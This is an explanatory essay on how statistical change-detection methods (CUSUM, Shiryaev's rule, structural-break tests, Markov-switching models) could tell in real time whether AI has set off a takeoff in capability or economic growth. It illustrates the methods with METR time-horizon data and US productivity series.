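# Detecting an AI-driven regime change in real time

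## What a regime change is, and what detecting it in real time requires

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates a series of measurements. For example, an economy that has grown at 2 per cent a year for decades might move to 5 per cent and stay there. Takeoff is a regime change in which AI makes AI progress or economic growth much faster than its earlier trend. The idea of takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", with each generation building a more capable successor.

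A takeoff would be hard to detect while it was happening because its first trace would be a few high readings at the end of a series, and the same readings could come from measurement error, a single improvement that raises the level once, or a new growth path. Data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, show the difficulty. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for 98 per cent of the variation. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models from the same data. On that curve, growth had already begun to slow, with the turning point on 6 June 2025. The S-curve ran closer to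 the raw horizons, but this is weak evidence for it because METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues concluded that the data alone could not rule out either path.

The latest model among the 15 points dated from November 2025. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had released about 720 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, many with computer-checked proofs. That is hard to reconcile with a plateau, but nobody looking at the 15 points had this evidence.

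### How much faster counts as takeoff

"Much faster" needs a number before anyone can test for it. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, and expected it to be slow. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. The measure is clear, but applying it takes years. A commenter on the essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagined US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. The commenter thought an observer would only start to concede at the end of the seven years that a new growth mode might have begun.

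The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, set the threshold for a singularity at economic growth of 20 per cent a year. Output growing at that rate doubles in 3.8 years, close to Christiano's four-year doubling. Nordhaus also proposed a mechanism for a singularity and indicators of its approach. If producers can easily substitute information capital (computers, software and the like) for labour, this capital takes over a growing share of production. Since the economy also produces the capital, growth reinforces itself. In one simulation, with fairly easy substitution and the productivity of capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth went "off the charts" only after about 70 years, and an observer would have seen nothing dramatic for most of that time.

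A third kind of measure compares the pace of AI progress with its own past pace, rather than tracking output. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divides the slope of capability after an estimated breakpoint by the slope before it. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) applies a similar measure to physical technology, counting how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in one calendar year. AI progress could double in speed while world output kept to its old path, so whether takeoff has begun can depend on the measure used.

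### Jumps, slopes and rising growth rates

If an index has grown by 10 per cent a period and now stands at 100, its trend puts the next reading at 110. Three different processes could produce a reading of 120 instead.

| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend (10% growth) | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 |
| Level jump, then 10% again | 100 | 120 | 132 | 145 | 160 | 176 |
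| Change of slope (20% growth) | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 |
| Rising growth rate (20%, 30%, 40%…) | 100 | 120 | 156 | 218 | 328 | 524 |

At period 1, the readings for the jump, the change of slope and the rising growth rate are identical. If each reading may be wrong by 5 per cent either way, the range of possible readings for the change of slope still overlaps with each of the other two at period 2. The three ranges no longer overlap at period 3.

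The reading of 120 might also have reflected no real change. *Detection and Statistical Modeling of Birth-Death Anomaly* (2019) defines the statistical terms for the alternatives: an additive anomaly disturbs a single observation, a transitory change is a spike that fades over a few periods, and a level shift is a permanent step. A level shift is hard to confirm because the gap it opens never grows. The index stays 9 per cent above the old trend, and an observer can only wait for enough readings to average out the error. A change of slope can be detected sooner because, on a logarithmic scale, the gap from the old trend widens in proportion to time. If the growth rate itself rises steadily, the gap widens roughly with the square of time.

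### Faster than exponential, with or without an asymptote

The bottom row of the table looks like the start of an explosion, and it would count as one in a common family of models. These models set the rate of change of capability *A* equal to *kA<sup>r</sup>*. If *r* = 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to two millennia of world population. Li and colleagues recall that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and note that world population was still finite a month before that date.

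*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that whether faster-than-exponential growth leads to a vertical asymptote depends on the formula chosen. If *A* grows at a positive rate *f(A)*, the time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f(A)* from the starting level upward, and there is an asymptote only if that integral is finite. With *f(A)* = *A* log *A*, growth outpaces every exponential, but the integral is infinite, so there is no asymptote.

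Such cases are rare in continuous models, but they become the normal case once the model includes what Ord calls the generation time, the time one feedback loop takes, from designing and training an AI system to setting it to work on the next one. If each loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many loops fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so no asymptote can occur, however large the gains. An asymptote requires loop times that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. In a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Loop times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit. Li and colleagues reach a matching result with a different model, where any fixed delay before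 new systems join the research removes the asymptote. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially in that model. With a three-month delay, and values chosen for illustration, its logarithm doubles about every six months.

Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero. A new way of printing chips takes decades to develop, and a better pretraining method takes months. A model can redesign the software around it in seconds, but doing only that soon yields little further improvement. Growth would then likely start as an exponential at human speed. Its rate would rise as generation times shorten, then settle into a much steeper exponential before growth levels off. An observer would see the pattern in the bottom row of the table give way to a steep version of the pattern in the row above it.

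No alarm based on measurements over a finite period can confirm or rule out an asymptote, because whether a curve has one depends on its whole future course. Even growth that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent a month, and kept rising in that pattern, would never produce one. Growth can also be dangerous without an asymptote. A constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. An observer can hope to determine only whether growth has left its old path.

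Whether progress appears to accelerate gradually can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and Ord sees no agreed way to choose between such scales for AI in general. Time horizons could also go to infinity simply because a model had become perfectly reliable on the kind of task in the test. A sharp break depends less on the choice of scale, because a smooth change of scale can bend a straight line but cannot put a corner in it.

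### Why hindsight is easier

A real-time estimate uses only the data available on the date it refers to, so it is less precise than one made later with data from both sides of that date. A historian in 2030 who wants to know whether AI progress changed speed in early 2026, for example, will have years of data from before and after. In a straight-line fit to a long run of evenly spaced readings with independent errors, the variance of the fitted value is about four times as large at the last reading as in the middle. The slope after a break is even harder to estimate. Three readings give a very rough estimate, but each doubling of the number of readings cuts the variance about eightfold, so the next few readings provide most of the information an observer wants.

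Some questions about the last observation in a series cannot be answered. A well-known procedure by Chen and Liu (1993) sorts unusual values into types, such as level shifts and temporary changes. According to *Time Series Analysis and Forecasting*, part of the manual for the IMSL numerical software library, the procedure cannot classify an unusual value if it is the last observation.

Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements a perfectly informed observer would need to see to distinguish accelerating from steady progress, in a model where AI research advances by separate improvements. The observer knows the exact time of every improvement, the starting rate and the precise acceleration to look for. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way. Let *ℓ* be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm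 of the rate at which new ones arrive. For small *ℓ*, the number of improvements needed is about 3.2 × *ℓ*<sup>−2/3</sup>, because the evidence grows with the cube of the number observed.

The size of each improvement strongly affects how early an observer can detect the acceleration. In an example where capability initially doubles about every four and a half months, an observer can reach a verdict after 130 improvements of 1 per cent each. That takes under seven months on average and leaves about ten before the model's asymptote. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but these take 17 months and leave less than two. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and the asymptote would disappear if the loop had a minimum time. Larger, less frequent improvements would still delay detection without the asymptote, and METR's 15 leading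 models were spread over nearly seven years. Real observers are also at a disadvantage compared with the ideal one because they don't know the true starting rate or when the acceleration began.

### Forecasting, detection and attribution

Arguments about takeoff often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is the forecasting question of what will happen. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a conditional forecast. It estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, probably outpacing the growth in research effort, and infers that fully automated AI research could keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips. Even if that inference is right, it doesn't show whether the acceleration has started.

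Detecting a regime change means establishing that the process behind a series has already changed. This doesn't require a theory of why it changed, and the change may turn out to be small or short of any takeoff threshold. Attribution means showing that AI produced the change, rather than more computing power, staff or another cause. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents were running for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. As Li and colleagues point out, this measures activity, not effective research labour, and OpenAI acknowledged that growing computing power made the figures harder to interpret. Changes in national statistics are also hard to attribute to AI. Nordhaus treats rising productivity growth as the central prediction of the singularity hypothesis but concedes that it could have other causes.

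AI can also matter a great deal without causing a break in the trend. According to Cotra, some sceptics think automated research may be needed just to keep science going at its previous pace. AI would then account for much of the progress, but the series would continue on its previous trend.

### The order in which effects should appear

A takeoff would reach some data series before others. Model capabilities should move first, since the rest depends on them, followed by the speed of AI research. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* expects companies to automate software research before anything else, and that feedback loop also has the shortest lag, the time to train a new model. Chip production needs new factories, so it comes last of the three types. Investment could follow quickly or even rise earlier, because investors pay for what they expect. Adoption is slower. Businesses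 took years or decades to learn how to use steam and electricity, as an early reader reminded Nordhaus. Productivity and jobs would change last.

AI's small initial share of the economy further delays the signal in total output. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and notes that the AI part may have no major effect on the total until it is close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for 1 per cent of output and doubles every year while the rest grows at 3 per cent. Total growth is 4 per cent in the first year, which a statistician could easily attribute to a good year. Growth reaches about 10 per cent in the fourth year and 24 per cent in the sixth.

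People disagree about how long the gaps between these stages would be. On the fast view that Cotra describes, accelerating AI research produces systems far beyond human ability within months while physical technology barely changes, and then decades or centuries of technical progress arrive almost at once. In that case, the only early signs would be in benchmarks and records from inside AI companies. On the slow view, the loop cannot close until machines also do the physical work of making chips and power plants, so signs of it would appear in factories before AI had automated all of science.

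## How a sequential alarm works, and why speed costs false alarms

A sequential alarm is a rule for deciding, after each new reading, whether to raise the alarm or wait for more data. Ordinary significance tests do not suit this task well. A test with a 5 per cent error rate, run on each new quarterly figure, would raise a false alarm about once every five years even if the economy never changed. Tests for a break at an unknown date usually apply to a series of fixed length, whereas a sequential alarm has to control its errors for as long as monitoring continues.

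The first such rules came from factories, where in the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart plotted measurements on a chart and called for an inspection whenever one fell outside set limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) that this method is simple but slow to detect small changes, because it tests each reading alone. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive readings instead, a rule called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

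### Page's rule, step by step

To use the rule, an observer needs a description of how readings behave before the change and another of how they behave after it. Each new reading then gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how probable the reading is under the "after" description, divided by how probable it is under the "before" description. A positive score favours a change. The running total *S* starts at zero and follows

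*S(t)* = max(0, *S(t−1)* + score of reading *t*),

and the alarm fires when *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

Suppose the readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The score of a reading *x* is then *x*²/2 − (*x* − 1)²/2 = *x* − 0.5. The average score is −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. The following example uses seven possible readings and *h* = 4.

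| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value *x* | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Score *x* − 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Total *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The alarm fires at the seventh reading. No single value reached 2, so a Shewhart chart with the usual limits of three standard deviations would not have raised an alarm.

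Without the floor at zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, and a real change would have to cancel all of it before the alarm could fire. The floor also gives a rough estimate of the breakpoint. *S* always equals the evidence for a change counted from the starting date that makes that evidence strongest, which is the date just after *S* last stood at zero. In the example, this is the third reading.

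A single reading of 4.5 would also set off this alarm, since it adds 4. A one-off jump in the level of output can therefore trigger a CUSUM on growth, and only later readings will show that growth has not changed permanently.

### The price of a quick alarm

A lower threshold catches a real change sooner but fires more often on noise. Page measured the second effect by the average run length, the average time the rule runs before it fires falsely when nothing has changed. For the rule in the example, the trade looks like this:

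| Threshold *h* | Average run length | Average delay after a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 120 readings | 6.4 readings |
| 4 | about 340 readings | 8.4 readings |
| 5 | about 930 readings | 10.4 readings |

Raising the threshold by one unit delays detection by two more readings and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. The delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of the average run length, the average number of readings before a false alarm.

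Lorden (1971) proved this pattern in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, sets out the argument. It begins with a simpler test that adds up scores from one fixed starting date and has no floor at zero. If nothing has changed, the chance that the test's total ever reaches *h* is at most *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>. Page's rule is equivalent to starting a new test like this at every reading and raising the alarm when any test's total reaches *h*. By Lorden's theorem, the average run length of this combined rule is at least *e*<sup>*h*</sup>, so an observer who wants an average run length of at least *g* can set *h* = ln *g*.

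After a change, the total climbs by an average amount *I* per reading, so it needs about ln(*g*)/*I* readings to reach the threshold. For a shift in the average of normally distributed readings,

*I* = (shift / standard deviation)² / 2.

Halving the shift makes *I* four times smaller and the delay about four times longer. Lorden also proved that, in the limit where false alarms become very rare, no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than Page's. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure of delay at any average run length, provided the observer has correctly described the readings before and after the change.

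"Worst case" here means the least favorable combination of the date of the change and the readings before it. For Page's rule, the worst time for a change is when *S* is at zero, because any higher total is already closer to the alarm threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee report an interpretation of this criterion in which an opponent watches the data and picks the date of the change to delay the alarm as much as possible. Nobody would time a takeoff to start when *S* is at zero, so a typical delay would be somewhat shorter than the worst case.

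The average run length can also mislead because false alarms come at irregular intervals. When they are rare, the waiting time is roughly exponentially distributed, so a rule that averages one false alarm in 20 years has about a one-in-five chance of producing one within the first five. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, describes a stricter requirement he proposed in 1998, which caps the probability of a false alarm within any window of a chosen length. Someone who will act on an alarm during the next three years may care more about that probability than about an average over decades.

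### Shiryaev's rule: starting from a prior

In the early 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed a Bayesian rule that tracks the probability *p* that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when *p* passes a fixed level. Before seeing the data, the observer must choose a prior, which gives a probability to each possible date of the change. In the standard version, a change that has not yet happened has the same probability *ρ* of happening in each period.

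The observer updates *p* in two steps after each new reading. The first step allows for the chance that the change has arrived since the last reading, which raises *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*. The second converts this probability to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the new reading, which is *e*<sup>*x*−0.5</sup> in the example above. If the alarm fires when *p* reaches 95 per cent, the chance that it comes before the change is at most 5 per cent. Given the right prior, no rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

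The answer can depend heavily on the prior. After the seven readings in the example, the rule gives a 15 per cent probability of a change if *ρ* is 0.1 per cent per reading, 64 per cent if *ρ* is 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if *ρ* is 5 per cent. Two people who disagree about how likely takeoff was beforehand can therefore apply the same rule to the same readings and still disagree about whether takeoff has begun.

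For very small false-alarm probabilities *α*, the delay is roughly |ln *α*| / (*I* + |ln(1 − *ρ*)|). The second term in the denominator comes from the prior. With this kind of prior, time alone pushes *p* upward, and Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that if the data carry little information, the rule does little more than raise an alarm on a date fixed in advance. The standard prior also assumes that the change will certainly come, which many people doubt about takeoff. An observer who shares that doubt can assign some probability to "never", but must then choose that probability too.

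When the prior is not fully known, empirical Bayes methods estimate the unknown parts from earlier cases. Karunamuni and Zhang study a detection rule of this kind in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*. This approach may work for a machine that has broken down many times, but there is no record of earlier AI takeoffs to learn from.

Letting *ρ* shrink towards zero gives the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which needs no prior. It adds up the evidence for every possible starting date of the change, whereas Page's rule uses only the date with the strongest evidence. According to *Beyond boundaries*, Page's rule tends to be faster when the change comes soon after monitoring begins, and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule when it comes late. For most purposes, the difference matters less than the amount of noise in the data.

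### How long a rise in productivity growth would take to detect

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is an obvious series to watch, but its quarterly growth is very noisy. Between 1995 and mid-2016, growth averaged about 2 per cent at an annual rate. The standard deviation was about 2.3 percentage points in the first published figures and about 2.7 after years of revision. The calculations below use a standard deviation of 3 points to be cautious.

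Suppose an observer accepts one false alarm in 20 years, so that *g* is 80 quarters. For a lasting rise of 1 point, *I* is (1/3)²/2, or 1/18, and Lorden's formula gives a delay of 79 quarters. That figure cannot be right for the best possible rule, because an alarm that fired at random, regardless of the data, with a 1-in-80 chance each quarter would have the same average run length and a delay of 80 quarters.

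The trouble is that the formula describes the limit of very rare false alarms, and one in 80 readings is not rare enough when each reading carries so little information. More accurate formulas exist for a signal that an observer watches continuously:

*g* = (*e*<sup>*h*</sup> − *h* − 1) / *I* and delay = (*h* + *e*<sup>−*h*</sup> − 1) / *I*.

With a small adjustment to the threshold, the two formulas also work well for separate readings, unless the shift is large compared with the noise. Solving the first formula for *h* and substituting the result into the second gives a delay of about 21 quarters for the 1-point rise. The next table compares the two calculations with a Shewhart-style rule that uses each quarter's reading alone, all with an average run length of 20 years. The last row of the CUSUM column is adjusted because no alarm can fire before the first reading.

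| Lasting rise in growth | Lorden's formula | CUSUM, more accurate | Each quarter judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 79 quarters | 21 quarters (5 years) | 35 quarters (9 years) |
| 3 points | 9 quarters | 6 quarters (1.4 years) | 9 quarters (2.3 years) |
| 10 points | 0.8 quarters | just over 1 quarter | just over 1 quarter |

Veeravalli and Banerjee found a similar gap when they simulated Shiryaev's rule for a shift of one standard deviation. With a 12 per cent chance of a false alarm, the average delay was 6.9 readings, while a refined version of the limiting formula predicted 10.3. When false alarms were about 20,000 times rarer, the average delay was 27.6 readings and the formula predicted 30.2.

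How much a CUSUM helps depends mostly on the size of the change. If growth jumped from 2 per cent to 20 per cent, the rate Nordhaus takes as the mark of a singularity, the first growth figure would make it obvious and a CUSUM would add nothing. A CUSUM helps most with modest changes, but it would still take about five years to detect a 1-point rise, or about four if the standard deviation is taken as 2.3 points. By then an observer might have learned more from other evidence.

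Reducing false alarms also delays detection much more when the change is small. Going from one false alarm every 20 years to one every 200 would increase the detection time from 6 quarters to 10 for a 3-point rise, and from 5 years to 13 for a 1-point rise. Accepting a false alarm every five years would cut the delay to about 3 quarters for the 3-point rise and 9 quarters for the 1-point rise. How many false alarms to accept depends on what people would do in response to one.

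The prior also matters more when the change is small. An observer who gives a 1-point rise a 5 per cent chance of starting in any quarter adds 0.051 per quarter to the denominator of Shiryaev's delay formula. The data add 1/18 (0.056), so nearly half of the movement towards an alarm would come from the passage of time rather than from the data.

These delays are measured in quarters of data, and the data arrive late. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its first estimate of productivity growth within 40 days of the end of a quarter, so the first figure to reflect a change on 1 January could appear as late as May. The Bureau then revises the estimate. For quarters from 2001 to 2020, the third estimate differed from the first by between −1.0 and +1.4 points about 80 per cent of the time, so a revision can be as large as the rise an observer is looking for. The sensible response is to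 recalculate *S* from the latest version of the data each time, and to accept that some alarms will disappear when the figures are revised.

### When the assumptions fail

All these delays are calculated as if the observer knew the old growth rate exactly, but in practice the observer estimates it from past data. If quarterly growth figures have a standard deviation of 3 points, their average over ten years has a standard error of about half a point. If true growth had always been half a point higher than the observer's estimate, the alarm tuned to a 1-point rise would fire falsely every 9 years on average instead of every 20. A longer history gives a more precise average, but the old growth rate is also more likely to have changed during it.

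The observer doesn't know the size of the change in advance either, but Page's rule needs an assumed size to compute its scores. The rule subtracts half the assumed shift at each step, so if the true shift is less than half the assumed one, the average score stays negative and only a chance run of high readings can set off the alarm. With one false alarm in 20 years, this matters little because the threshold is low enough for such runs to reach. A rule tuned to a 3-point rise detects a 1-point rise in about 23 quarters, compared with 21 for a rule tuned correctly. With one false alarm in 200 years, the same mistake lengthens the delay from 13 years to about 20.

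One remedy is to try every possible starting date and size of shift at each step, and use the combination that fits best. Another is to average the evidence over a range of sizes. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that both methods match the limiting delay of a rule given the true size. But neither can use a simple running total like Page's, so the observer has to go back over the past data, or at least a recent window of it, at every step. Trying many sizes also gives noise more chances to look like a change, so the observer must set a higher threshold to compensate.

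A CUSUM built for independent readings fires too often when strong quarters tend to follow strong quarters, because it mistakes such runs for a change. Lai showed in 1998 that the theory still holds if each score compares the new reading with what the earlier ones predict. The limiting delay is still ln(*g*)/*I*, where *I* is now the long-run average of these scores after the change. But the same shift now carries less information. In a simple model where the correlation is 0.3 between adjacent quarters and fades steadily after that, *I* falls by almost half. Negative correlation has the opposite effect. If statisticians overstate output in one quarter but not the next, growth will look too high and then too low, and this kind of noise is easier to average out.

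The assumption that the change is sudden may be the one that fits takeoff worst. Suppose productivity growth rises steadily by 3 points over three years. The average score of a rule tuned to a 3-point increase stays negative until the increase reaches 1.5 points, when it is zero. That takes six quarters, and only then would evidence begin to build up reliably. If growth kept rising, each quarter would bring stronger evidence than the last. Lai's result does not cover that case, because it requires the average evidence per reading to settle at a constant value. The delay would depend on the path of growth, and to estimate it in advance, an observer would have to simulate the paths they thought most likely.

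## Testing for a break near the end of a series

Page's and Shiryaev's rules require a description of how readings behave before and after a change. Economists more often start with a finished series and test whether one average growth rate fits all of it. These tests are least reliable at the end of the series, where a takeoff would first appear.

### Known and unknown break dates

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. The observer picks a date in advance, fits a model to the whole series and adds up the squared errors, *S*. Separate fits to the readings before and after the date give *S*<sub>0</sub> and *S*<sub>1</sub>. Two fits never leave larger errors than one, so the test measures whether the improvement is more than chance would produce. Van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, writes the statistic for *T* readings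 as

*W* = *T* × (*S* − *S*<sub>0</sub> − *S*<sub>1</sub>) / (*S*<sub>0</sub> + *S*<sub>1</sub>).

Suppose the squared errors for 80 quarters of productivity growth sum to 720 around a single average and 680 around separate averages before and after the possible break. *W* is then 4.7. If there were no break, *W* would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the test indicates a break.

This reasoning fails if the observer chose the date after looking at the data. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that the shock slowed growth because growth slowed after it, so the paper rejects a conventional test at that date as invalid. It is the same mistake to date a takeoff from the release of an AI model because a series turned upward soon afterwards.

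Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, supplied the theory for a test that allows for searching over many dates. The observer calculates *W* at every eligible date, takes the largest value, and compares it with the largest value that a series without a break would produce. Economists call this the sup-F or sup-W test. The search raises the 5 per cent threshold in the example from 3.84 to about 8.8, so a *W* of 4.7 no longer counts as evidence of a break. The manual for Stata, a statistics program, recommends averaging *W* over all the dates when the change is small, because the average is then more sensitive than the maximum.

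A series may also contain several breaks. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, showed that their number and dates can be estimated by finding one break at a time. The observer locates the break that most reduces the squared errors, splits the series there, and tests each part again until no further break is statistically significant. According to van Norden, the economist Luca Benati found "surprisingly little" evidence of changes in productivity growth with these tests. Benati thought the growth rate might drift gradually, which a test for sharp breaks can easily miss.

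### The untestable last three years

If the candidate date is close to either end of the series, one of the two fits uses only a few readings and *W* becomes erratic. Andrews suggested leaving out the first and last 15 per cent of the series, and most researchers do so. With 80 quarters of data ending in September 2026, this removes 12 quarters at each end, so the test could not consider any break after September 2023.

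Trimming less of the series causes more false alarms. Van Norden simulated 10,000 series of 652 months with no break and applied the test at the nominal 5 per cent level. The test found a break in 5.9 per cent of them with the usual trimming and in 8.6 per cent with a 5 per cent trim. Using a shorter series doesn't solve the problem, because the test needs enough readings after the break. With 120 months and a 20 per cent trim, which leaves out 24 months at each end, the false-alarm rate was about 9 per cent.

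A strong enough result can hold up when its probability is recalculated by simulation. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, tested US manufacturing productivity with a 5 per cent trim and found a break. The paper reported a 0.16 per cent probability that chance would produce such a large statistic. Van Norden's simulations put the probability at 0.97 per cent, which is still low enough to support Hansen's conclusion.

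In 2003 Andrews proposed a different test for the end of a series. For a suspected break six quarters ago, the observer measures how far growth in the last six quarters lies from the old model's predictions, then does the same for every earlier run of six quarters. If the errors in the latest run are larger than those in 95 per cent of the earlier runs, the test indicates a break. The test does not require an estimate of the new growth rate, but it could also indicate a break if growth became more volatile without becoming faster.

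Van Norden estimated how quickly this test would detect a rise in Canadian productivity growth from 1.4 per cent a year. The chance of detection reached 50 per cent within a year if growth tripled, after about six quarters if it doubled, and after about five years if it rose by half. These estimates assume that the observer tests for a break at the correct date. When van Norden ran the test on the data available in each quarter from 1990 to 2009, most of the apparent breaks fell in recessions. Strong evidence of a change in 1999 disappeared when Statistics Canada revised its output figures in May 2002.

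### Testing again with every new reading

An observer watching for takeoff would repeat the test whenever new data arrived. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. Tests on a growing series overlap, so the chance rises more slowly. Testing a running average after each of 20 equal batches of data gives at least one false alarm about 25 per cent of the time. But the chance keeps rising with more tests, and Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that an ordinary test repeated for ever will signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This happens because a running total of pure noise eventually wanders beyond any fixed multiple of its standard deviation.

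Their remedy is a boundary that widens fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm over the whole future at a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. The observer first needs a history period in which nothing changed. One of their two procedures compares updated estimates with those from the history period, and the other, a form of CUSUM, adds up forecasting errors.

For an average growth rate, the first procedure works as follows. Let *m* be the number of readings in the history period, *k* the number since monitoring began, and *σ* the standard deviation of the readings. With a boundary of the type Chu and colleagues used, the alarm fires when the new average differs from the old one by more than

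*σ* × √(1/*k* + 1/*m*) × √(7.78 + ln(1 + *m*/*k*)).

The product of the first two factors is the standard error of the difference. The last factor is the number of standard errors required, which is 3.3 after one year of monitoring with a 20-year history and never falls below 2.8. An ordinary test would require 1.96. The next table assumes noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the productivity example in the last section.

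| Time since monitoring began | Total excess growth needed, summed over quarters | Average excess growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 points | 5.1 points |
| 3 years | 35 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 years | 46 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 years | 69 points | 1.7 points |

A 3-point rise that began when monitoring did would take nearly three years to reach this boundary, compared with six quarters for the CUSUM set to allow one false alarm in 20 years. A 1-point rise would take about 160 years, even if the estimate of the old average were exactly right. The estimate always has some error, and collecting more data after the change cannot remove it.

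*Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) explains that a rule designed around an average run length will eventually fire even if nothing changes, whereas the approach of Chu and colleagues keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm small. An observer interested in the next five years doesn't need protection against false alarms in the distant future. A closed-end version of the test, which has a fixed last date, can therefore use a lower boundary.

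The shape of the boundary also affects the detection delay. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024) describes a family of boundaries with an adjustable parameter between 0 and 1/2, where higher values shorten the delay. If the change comes long after monitoring began, the readings from before the change dilute the evidence. Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000) found in simulations that estimates from a moving window of recent data compared well with the 1996 method in such cases.

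### Real-time and retrospective probabilities

Break tests treat each change as the start of a new period, but some economic states recur. The economist James Hamilton developed a Markov-switching model for these recurring states. In the model, the economy is always in one of several hidden states, each with its own average growth rate, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

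In *The Econbrowser Recession Indicator Index*, Hamilton applies the model to US output. Average annualised growth is 3.9 per cent in expansions and −1.5 per cent in recessions, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points in both. An expansion has a 94 per cent chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 70 per cent chance.

Suppose the probability of recession last quarter was 5 per cent. Allowing for a possible switch raises it to 9 per cent for this quarter. If output then shrinks at an annual rate of 1 per cent, which is about three times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, the probability rises to 24 per cent. This is the filtered probability, which uses only data up to that quarter. If output shrinks at a rate of 2 per cent in the next quarter, the probability that the recession had already begun by the earlier quarter rises from 24 to 50 per cent, because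 recessions tend to last. Economists call this retrospective figure the smoothed probability.

A chart of smoothed probabilities can make a turning point look much clearer than it was at the time. Hamilton waits one extra quarter before publishing a probability and declares a recession only when it exceeds 67 per cent. For the eight recessions from 1969 to 2020, the declaration came 7 to 16 months after the start of the quarter in which the model dated the recession's beginning. Declarations before 2005 were simulated. Growth differed by more than 5 percentage points between expansions and recessions, much more than most proposed near-term effects of AI on growth.

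Estimates can also reverse. James Kahn and Robert Rich built a switching model for US productivity growth, and van Norden followed its published estimates for the first quarter of 2006. In September 2006, the estimated probability that productivity had been in its low-growth state that quarter was well under 10 per cent. By December 2008 it was well over 95 per cent, and by March 2010 it had fallen below 60 per cent.

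There is no past takeoff to fit the model to, so an observer who added a state with 20 per cent growth would have to invent its properties. One extreme reading can also distort the estimates for the states already in the model. The collapse in output in the second quarter of 2020 distorted Hamilton's estimates, and he has kept the parameters fixed since then.

### How long a change of slope takes to show

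A change in slope can take much less time to detect than a shift in an average, provided the noise does not accumulate. This is because the gap between the series and its old trend keeps widening after the slope changes.

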